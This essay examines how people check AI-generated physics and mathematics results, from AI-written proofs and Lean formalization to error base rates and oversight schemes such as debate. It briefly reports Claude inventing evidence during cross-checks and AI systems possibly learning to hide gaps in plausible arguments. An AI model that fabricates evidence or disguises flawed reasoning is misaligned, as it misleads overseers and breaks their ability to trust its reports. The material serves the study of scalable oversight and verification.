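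The answer was too long for anyone to check by reading it. Written out in full, one part has 30 billion terms, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). But physicists know a lot about how such an amplitude must behave, and they can test a result against that knowledge. *An eight loop amplitude*, the paper behind the 2023 record, reports that the eight-loop result passed tests in several special situations, such as when two particles are nearly parallel. The eight-loop calculation relied on antipodal duality, a relation that let physicists obtain most of the amplitude from a different quantity they had already calculated. The tests therefore also supported the duality, much as the count of cubics supported mirror symmetry. DSI's *AI for Scattering Amplitudes*, a project description from the University of Wisconsin, describes amplitudes in this kind of theory as difficult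 to guess but easy to check.

Von Hippel was impressed by the price but not greatly surprised. In *It Got to My Field*, on his blog 4gravitons (2026), he described the method as a clear but not easy recipe that physicists had refined over several papers. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid him for his article, but he kept control of his conclusions. He has not seen the model's logs, but he notes that Fable 5.1 was a public model, so other scientists would soon find out if the company had exaggerated. 张 adds that physicists still need to examine the details of Claude's method.

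### Reading the derivation and testing the answer

The four results differed in how much an expert had to read before deciding whether to accept them.

| Result | What an expert had to read | What an expert could test without reading the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| C-parameter near 3/4 | Every step, in the end | Whether μ drops out, and whether the first terms match direct calculations |
| Criterion for nonlinear theories | The definition of the criterion | Whether it gives the right verdict on theories already understood |
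| Gluon formula | The formula and the hand-calculated cases | Whether it obeys the recursion and the soft theorem |
| Nine-loop amplitude | The statement of the problem | Whether two calculations agree, and how the amplitude behaves in special situations |

A test that doesn't require reading the work may still require an expert to run it. Schwartz's cross-checks took minutes, but he had to know which ones to ask for and recognise when Claude had invented the evidence. Oppenheim needed to know which theories already had a settled answer. They had an advantage over the models that reviewed the same work because they could bring in facts that the write-up left out.

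The tests also differed in how much of the answer they checked. The recursion fixes the gluon amplitude for every number of particles, so a formula that satisfies it is correct for all of them. The cross-checks on the C-parameter were less complete, because a calculation can be independent of μ and still contain a wrong constant. Schwartz therefore had to read the details as well, which took him about a week for one paper. Mathematicians faced with hundreds of AI proofs at once cannot give each one that much attention.

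These tests can be applied even if the written derivation doesn't reflect how the model found its answer, but the expert and the model must have the same problem in mind. The criterion for nonlinear theories failed on this point. Von Hippel had expected AI companies to consult an academic before attempting one of his problems, and was uncomfortable that Anthropic contacted Dixon only after Claude had finished. He wrote on 4gravitons that the company happened to pick a problem that was "particularly easy to verify". He told its physicists that before trying another, they should talk to a scientist who worked on it, to make sure they understood the problem and had a plan for checking the answer.

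## Hundreds of AI proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the top tier of its chatbot. Schwartz needed about a week to check the details of one AI-written physics paper. At that pace, one expert would need nearly 14 years to check the whole release.

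The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each made up of a problem and the papers about it. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the families and special cases for another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed.

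Some of the results are major. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region near real part 1, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. Six weeks later, L. Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, showing that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2.

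OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, counts 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. A French article, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), counts 162 Lean-checked manuscripts out of 722, or 22 per cent. One manuscript can contain several main results, which may explain the difference. On either count, more than half of the release had no formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

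### Errors in the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Within days OpenAI also repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

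Other papers in the release depend on each other in the same way. One gives a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. An expert could check the whole proof, find no mistake, and still not know whether the theorem was true.

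Later checking found more errors. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived revision. Liu's group works on systems of this kind. The preprints also concerned prominent problems, so they are not a random sample of the release. Even so, they fit the pattern of Euler's 1735 derivation, a faulty argument for a true conclusion.

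All these errors were in written arguments. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the wrong sign. However, Lean does not check the manuscript that accompanies a formal proof, so a formalized theorem can be correct while its written proof contains a mistake. For the formalized results, the main doubt is whether Lean checked the theorem that mathematicians wanted proved.

### What a Lean check guarantees

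To prove a theorem formally, one writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks that each step follows from Lean's rules and axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated follows from those axioms and definitions.

This guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. Liu reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Nobody needs to read all those lines to accept the theorem.

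An overseer does need to make sure that nobody has weakened the check by adding an axiom or using a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished step with a warning. Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a theorem depends on. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, and included a file that lists twelve main theorems, where to find them and which axioms they use. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader can therefore check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. According to OpenAI's file, AI agents had done the review so far.

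The reader still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem. Euler's conjecture about fourth powers, which Elkies refuted in 1988, shows how the two can come apart. Someone might state Elkies's result in Lean as

`∃ a b c d : ℕ, a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4`

This means that there are natural numbers a, b, c and d that satisfy the equation. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 1⁴ + 0⁴ + 0⁴ = 1⁴ is a complete proof. Lean would correctly accept it, but Euler was asking about positive numbers. The statement needs the condition that a, b and c are greater than zero.

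Some of Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A formal statement can therefore look just like the textbook version but mean something different.

Careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean. People wrote and reviewed the translations by hand, and three AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team corrected its mistakes before releasing the collection, and nobody had found another by the time of writing. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had needed 511 fixes of this kind by October 2026.

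### Does the statement match the problem?

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, led to a real dispute of this kind. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that it can when an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* described this as resolving the Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize each.

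Liu disagrees, because mathematicians care mainly about the version without a force and expect it to be much harder. Under the official description of the prize problem, a breakdown with a suitably smooth force also counts, so OpenAI had some basis for its description. Liu notes that critics also questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Rerunning Lean cannot settle either disagreement, because both are about what the theorem should have been.

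Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. How much work this takes depends on the statement. The formal statement of the zeta function result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so there is little room for a mismatch. A statement that relies on hundreds of new definitions would take much longer to check, because a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

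*What the Machine Invented* (2026) later reviewed a selection of the results and judged several formal statements faithful, without compiling the Lean files. One of these concerns a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. In other cases the files covered less than the papers. For one family, they covered four of nine manuscripts and proved only supporting lemmas. For another, the statement first identified as faithful covered only the symmetric case. An overseer who saw only that a result came with Lean files could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main theorem.

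### Thirteen out of 700

Google DeepMind had run into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its system Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them. Early in 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at the company reported running it on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which a public database listed as open. Experts were able to grade 200 of its candidate answers clearly:

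| Expert verdict | Candidate answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but did not answer the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, and answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Of the 63 correct arguments, 50 answered the wrong question, much as 1⁴ + 0⁴ + 0⁴ = 1⁴ does. Requiring formal proofs would have stopped the 137 wrong arguments, but not these 50 if the formal statements had repeated the same misreadings.

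Most of the 13 problems weren't open, so 13 out of 700, or about 2 per cent, is not a success rate for solving open problems. Feng and colleagues found that eight already had solutions in the literature, and Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own. Liu gives an example from another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved an Erdős problem that turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

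The 700 problems are no better as a denominator. They include about 500 for which the experts had no clearly gradable answer, and they mix problems that few people had tried with problems that many experts had failed to solve. The same system would have scored a higher percentage on a list with more neglected problems.

An overseer usually needs to know instead how likely an answer is to be right once the AI has offered it. In this study, 31.5 per cent of the graded answers were correct in some sense, but only 6.5 per cent were correct answers to the intended question. Aletheia had already filtered these answers through its own checks, yet the experts still had to reject about fourteen for every useful one. Newer models may do much better, but experts would have to grade their answers too to find out.

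The same caution applies to OpenAI's 372 families from about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues note that this rate, about 9 per cent, is well below the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A different choice of problems could explain much of the gap. Neither figure measures the share of released proofs that are correct.

### The advisory group's recommendations

A week before the October release, nine mathematicians, including Edward Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, published advice on how to handle such a release. They called themselves the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had first approached some of them about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) traces OpenAI's approach to a public protest by mathematicians, *A Severe Misalignment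 of AI in Mathematics*.

The group drew on more than 600 replies to a survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If they do it anyway, the recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the result. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should publish it, submit it for peer review and give talks about it in the usual way. For proofs that nobody yet understands, the company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, rewrite each proof in a conventional style and follow several rules on disclosure. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only part of it:

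| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly which are formalized | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results and promised more |
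| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Stating clearly which proofs are formal serves the same purpose as the labels that Jaffe and Quinn proposed in 1993. Without the rule about failures, a company could attempt thousands of problems and announce only the best results. AGMAI also wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide how to spend the money, so that AI companies do not direct the research on their own results.

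The main disagreement is about understanding. AGMAI starts from the norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. When OpenAI released its August results, it accepted responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* but said that the arguments were the system's own. It argued that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about. A company can reasonably vouch for the conclusion of a formalized theorem without understanding the proof, but it has much less basis for doing so when the only proof is a manuscript that no expert has read.

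OpenAI also rejects the request to stop testing unreleased models. It says these tests help it build better tools for scientists and that it is working to release the model. Earlier access would let its critics rerun the problems and see how often the model fails.

Mathematicians' reactions varied widely. One said that a person who had done this would immediately win a Fields Medal, according to *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's mathematical advisers calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". Liu describes a divided profession in which some oppose any use of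 AI in mathematics.

### Who pays for the checking

"Verification has become the expensive step", Liu writes. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to generate. OpenAI paid for that, and the amount is small for the company, but a specialist who spends a week checking one of the manuscripts loses a week of other work.

AI referees could take on some of this work. In tests with a deliberately weak model, researchers measured how many wrong proofs each method caught while rejecting no more than 5 per cent of the right ones. On solutions to problems from mathematicians' current research, a vote among 16 answers caught 36 per cent of the wrong proofs. OSVerify caught 58 per cent, or 62 per cent after further training. If 30 of 100 proofs were wrong, and a referee caught 62 per cent of them while rejecting 5 per cent of the right ones, about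 66 right proofs and 11 wrong ones would pass. About one in seven accepted proofs would still be wrong.

Stronger models also miss errors. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and GPT models found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify then found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected.

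Formalization reduces the work much further. For the theorem on the zeta function, a specialist can read nine lines instead of 199 pages. But the specialist must know both the subject and Lean's conventions well enough to notice a missing condition, and the October release has about 300 formalized results to go through.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. One way to shorten a proof is to prove a repeated piece once and reuse it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the shortening possible this way, compared with 73 per cent for Mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs also contained many unnecessary intermediate claims. Both problems make the ideas harder for a reader to find, though they do not make the theorems less certain.

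Later in October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their field should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding how shared libraries are built. It also calls for new ways to evaluate research and warns that many of these changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

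## How often arguments turn out wrong

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often physicists' mathematical predictions fail. Published proofs are much easier to collect, but *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that gathers examples of mistakes, finds little evidence beyond anecdotes even for those. Researchers have measured some related quantities, however, which an overseer can use to make a starting estimate of how likely an AI's argument is to be wrong.

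### Why famous cases do not give a rate

Three of the physicists' predictions described earlier turned out right: Parisi's spin-glass formula, the exponents for branched polymers and the numbers of curves. Two turned out wrong: the 1975 spin-glass solution, and the claim that a three-dimensional magnet in a random field never orders. We can't infer a general success rate of 60 per cent from these five cases.

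One problem is selection effects. If people mostly remember the successes, the success rate looks higher than it is. Suppose physicists make 100 predictions and 60 are right. Mathematicians prove 30 of those, refute 10 of the wrong ones and never settle the other 60. The success rate among settled predictions is then 75 per cent. If later writers retell ten of the proofs and two of the refutations, the rate among the retold cases is 83 per cent. The bias can also go the other way, because writers who want cautionary tales, as Jaffe and Quinn did, collect failures.

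The unsettled predictions probably differ from the settled ones, because mathematicians choose problems that interest them and that they have some hope of solving. As of October 2025, nobody knew the correct free energy for the magnet with two groups of spins, so a tally could not count predictions about it as right or wrong.

Physicists also revise their predictions before anyone proves them, so their success rate depends on whether we count the earlier versions. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, they tried four other assumptions before the one behind Parisi's final formula. Counting those attempts lowers their success rate on this problem from one in one to one in five.

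### Faulty proofs and false theorems

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects faulty proofs, most of which have true conclusions. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematics, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, she could fix everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

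These are recollections, and Rota's is about one of the best mathematicians of his time. The essay suggests that mathematicians may have reliable instincts about what is true, or may work mainly on questions where their instincts are reliable. If so, the pattern may not hold for an AI, or for a person working outside a familiar field.

False theorems also survive for a long time. The Jacobian conjecture is that a map defined by polynomials is reversible if a certain quantity, computed from its derivatives, is never zero. Mathematicians treated the two-dimensional case as a theorem after a supposed proof in 1939, and published several more faulty proofs. In the 1960s a mathematician showed that all the known proofs failed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports that L. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026, which disproves the general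 conjecture but leaves the two-dimensional case unsettled.

A false theorem can do more damage than a faulty proof of a true one. Brent's *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* describes a false result in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors.

The closest thing to a large survey is *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025), which ran an automated checker on more than 37,000 papers. The checker flagged errors in 9.6 per cent of papers in numerical analysis and 6.5 per cent in geometric topology, but in none of 93 papers in category theory. These rates depend heavily on the checker's accuracy. For example, if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound papers, most of the errors it flagged in geometric topology would be false alarms. Rivin suggests that category theory may be easier to analyse automatically. Finding no errors in 93 papers is also consistent with a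 true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### What formalization exposed

Translating a proof into Lean is a more reliable way to find its errors, because Lean rejects any proof with a missing step. The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

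The proof had already had one serious gap. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983 but needed a further 1,221 pages, published in 2004, to finish it.

In October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete formal proof that dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under its staff's direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that most of the problems it found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. However, Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

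The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list of finite simple groups. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the 1986 proof relies on an assertion that has counterexamples. Huxiu names one of them, PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new result that avoids the false assertion, so the original theorem is true and the classification still holds, although the published proof had been wrong for 40 years.

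These figures suggest that serious errors are less common than Boas thought. Even if all 34 were in different articles, they would affect fewer than 7 per cent of the 500. But many people had studied this proof closely, so it may contain fewer errors than an ordinary set of papers.

The final theorem's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can complete a formal proof of a false theorem. If a team discovered that its target theorem was false, it would have to change the project, and the false theorem would not appear in a list of completed formalizations. To learn how often theorems are false, researchers would have to choose a sample of theorems before trying to formalize them and report every outcome.

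Formalization can also leave errors in the written proof uncounted, because an AI can replace a faulty step with a different argument that Lean accepts. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. By contrast, Axiom could list departures from the published record because its agents followed the original proof, as described in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

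People still need to check the formal statement of the classification carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting Lean results, says that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The guide calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a mistake that left a real simple group off the list would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. A mistake that made the list too broad would be easier to miss.

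### Measured error rates for AI proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six AI models on 1,010 problems, mostly from school-level competitions. Thirteen judges, who had all taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or the last stages of national selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect.

One part of the study used 112 problems with a definite final answer, such as a number. The judges checked whether the proofs that ended in the right answer were valid. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer about equally often, so someone who checked only the answers would have thought them about equally good at mathematics. But requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by about 8 per cent, while only 59.5 per cent of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

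Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

Across the whole collection, 43 per cent of the proofs were correct. This would be a poor base rate for other work, because Dekoninck and colleagues chose problems that the models would solve about half the time, and added harder ones when the models did too well.

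The models in that study are now old. More recently, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on proving all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did the whole set three times and made 9, 7 and 10 errors, an error rate of 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each did it once and made no errors.

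Models have clearly improved, but the two studies don't show by how much, because their problems were so different. Every proposition in the test was true and famous, and proofs of most of them were probably in the models' training data. Human experts reviewed all the suspected errors by Opus, whereas only an AI judge checked the newer models' proofs. Even if that judge missed nothing, a perfect score on 465 propositions is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

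Research problems are a harder test. Jin and colleagues describe First Proof, a project in which AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems, and their solutions to seven passed independent expert review. But experts found more than two-thirds of Aletheia's 200 graded answers to Erdős problems fundamentally wrong.

### Two beliefs that experts held without proof

Experts had long relied on unproved answers to two questions that AI systems settled in autumn 2026. One answer turned out to be false and the other true.

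The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

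*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains how OpenAI's model refuted this in October. The model's algorithm takes about 2^(an) steps, where a is proportional to log log n/√(log n) and eventually falls below any fixed c as n grows. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, a is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31 for n = 2¹⁰²⁴.

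Practical experience could not have revealed this algorithm's advantage. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. Decades of running programs on real 3-SAT problems were therefore consistent with both the hypothesis and the algorithm's existence. The remaining evidence for the hypothesis was that skilled people had looked for a faster method and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

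Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. For example, it implied that no method of finding k people in a large network who all know each other is much faster than trying every group of k. These results still show that the problems are hard if the hypothesis is true, but they no longer give any reason to believe that the problems are hard. Fortnow points out that the problems may be hard anyway, and that the new algorithm gives no improvement on the travelling salesman problem. Because researchers stated the assumption openly, everyone can tell which results have lost their support.

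A different kind of evidence supported the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. People had checked more than 12 trillion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros, any of which could have been off the line where the real part is 1/2, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* also says that Alpöge and Claude then proved the hypothesis in November. If the proof is correct, results that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

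Trillions of confirming examples do not by themselves make a belief safe. Polya's conjecture about prime factors holds for hundreds of millions of numbers before it fails, and the record gaps between primes did not reveal the flaw in Cramér's model that Maier's theorem exposed. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely it would have been if the belief were false. That likelihood was very high for 3-SAT. It is lower for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can say how much lower, because the first zero off the critical line could lie far beyond the twelve trillion already checked.

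Two cases are too few to show how good experts' judgment is, especially without knowing what odds the experts would have given beforehand. Jin and colleagues provide a larger sample. They searched nearly 33,000 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 for named open problems that people had worked on with substantial help from AI. The papers described 510 of these problems as fully resolved. The conjecture was true in 329 cases and false in 181, or 35 per cent.

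That share may be too high for conjectures in general. An AI can often find a counterexample more easily than a proof, so false conjectures may be over-represented in the sample. The figures also rely on the authors' descriptions, which nobody checked independently. Still, the sample gives some reason not to treat a conjecture as almost certain just because it has a name and has survived for years.

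### From a base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule combines a base rate, the share of similar claims that are true, with the result of a check. Suppose an AI makes 300 claims of some type and two-thirds are true, close to the share in that sample. An overseer then applies a check that every true claim passes, along with one false claim in ten. The 200 true claims pass, and so do 10 of the 100 false ones. The chance that a claim is true, given that it passed, is

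(2/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/10) = 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

Suppose a second check, used alone, also lets through one false claim in ten. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it removes nine of the ten remaining false claims. But if both checks tend to miss the same kinds of error, eight of the ten might pass again.

| Evidence | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that a claim is true |
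|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| One check | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Two independent checks | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Two checks with shared blind spots | 200 | 8 | 96% |

The independent check reduces the share of false claims from about one in 21 to one in 201, whereas the overlapping check reduces it only to one in 26. An overseer who wrongly assumed the overlapping check was independent would expect one false claim in every 201, when there would be about eight.

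The result also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that the overseer takes the base rate from. With a base rate of 90 per cent, passing the first check would raise the chance to 99 per cent. With Aletheia's rate of 13 useful answers in 200, the check would raise it to only 41 per cent.

The right reference class is often unclear. In 1979, a physicist could have classed the random-field prediction with series calculations near phase transitions, which had an excellent record, or with formal calculations about disordered magnets, which included the failure of 1975. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. An overseer can try several reasonable classes and see whether the decision changes. If it does, a better check is likely to help more than further argument about the base rate.

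Experiments suggest that an AI judge often repeats the same mistakes when it checks a proof several times. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 judged 89.3 per cent of proofs correctly in a single attempt. A majority vote of five independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 99 per cent of the time, but a majority vote over five attempts by GPT-5 was right only 90.8 per cent of the time. Mistakes by the human judges explain part of the shortfall. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each human judge was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, which would limit even a perfect AI to a score of about 95 per cent. That estimate assumes the human judges' mistakes were independent. It would be too low if two judges sometimes overlooked the same subtle error and therefore agreed.

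Most of the models were also worst at judging their own proofs. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9 per cent of its own proofs, but about 85 to 88 per cent of other models' proofs.

The Euclid test shows the same pattern in proof writing. If Claude Opus 4.6's 26 errors had fallen at random, an average of about 0.5 propositions would have gone wrong in two of the three runs, but four did. Li and colleagues call the errors incidental because no proposition went wrong in all three runs, but the overlap suggests that some propositions were especially likely to go wrong.

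Checks are more useful when they have different weaknesses. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, independent mathematicians ran it through several Lean proof-checkers. A checker can have bugs, as Lean has had, but separately written checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. However, using more checkers cannot show that a formal statement matches the paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

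## Requiring reasoning that a weaker judge can follow

Overseers can test an AI's answer directly or have a computer check a formal proof. A stricter policy is to reject any argument whose steps no person understands. AI safety researcher Sam Bowman described a version of this policy in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He hoped that whenever people rely on a system's answer, a person will have "fully understood why that answer is correct".

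The main reason for such a rule is that training an AI can favour plausible arguments over correct ones if people reward the answers they find convincing. Parisi admitted that he could not justify his steps, but an AI might have learned to write so that nobody notices the gaps. An overseer who can follow every step can at least see a gap, as Daniel Bernoulli saw the weak step in Euler's derivation.

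However, the rule can reject correct results. Nobody could justify Parisi's derivation in 1979, so the rule would have rejected his formula for more than twenty years. It would also have rejected the wrong solution of 1975, which used the same unjustified steps. A result can be wrong even when its method is understood, as the bug in the geometers' first count of cubics showed.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a person judge an argument without following all of it.

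### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Each AI gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A dispute about counting shows how this saves work. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169.

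1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 95 primes up to 500 and 74 above it.
2. Bob says that the second count is wrong. (The true figure is 73.)
3. Alice divides the 74 between the two halves of that range, Bob again picks the half with the error, and they continue.
4. After at most ten divisions, a single number is left. Alice has to say that 731, for example, is prime, and the judge finds that it equals 17 × 43.

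The judge checks one number and a few additions instead of a thousand numbers. For a range up to a million, the debate takes about twenty divisions. In theory, a judge limited to quick calculations could use debate to settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said only experiments could confirm this for any given setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time without debate and 88.9 per cent when two AIs with opposing answers chose which pixels to reveal.

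In the example about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the error. He can easily find out by counting the primes up to 1,000, but no computer could count them one by one up to a number hundreds of digits long. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the 2018 proposal assumed an honest debater with this kind of unrealistic computing power.

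### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Several problems were fixed by changing the rules. For example, debaters had been evasive or had used ambiguous words, so the new rules made them state definite claims and answer questions about what they meant. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody could locate, which Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument.

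Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For instance, if p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves remainder 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5.

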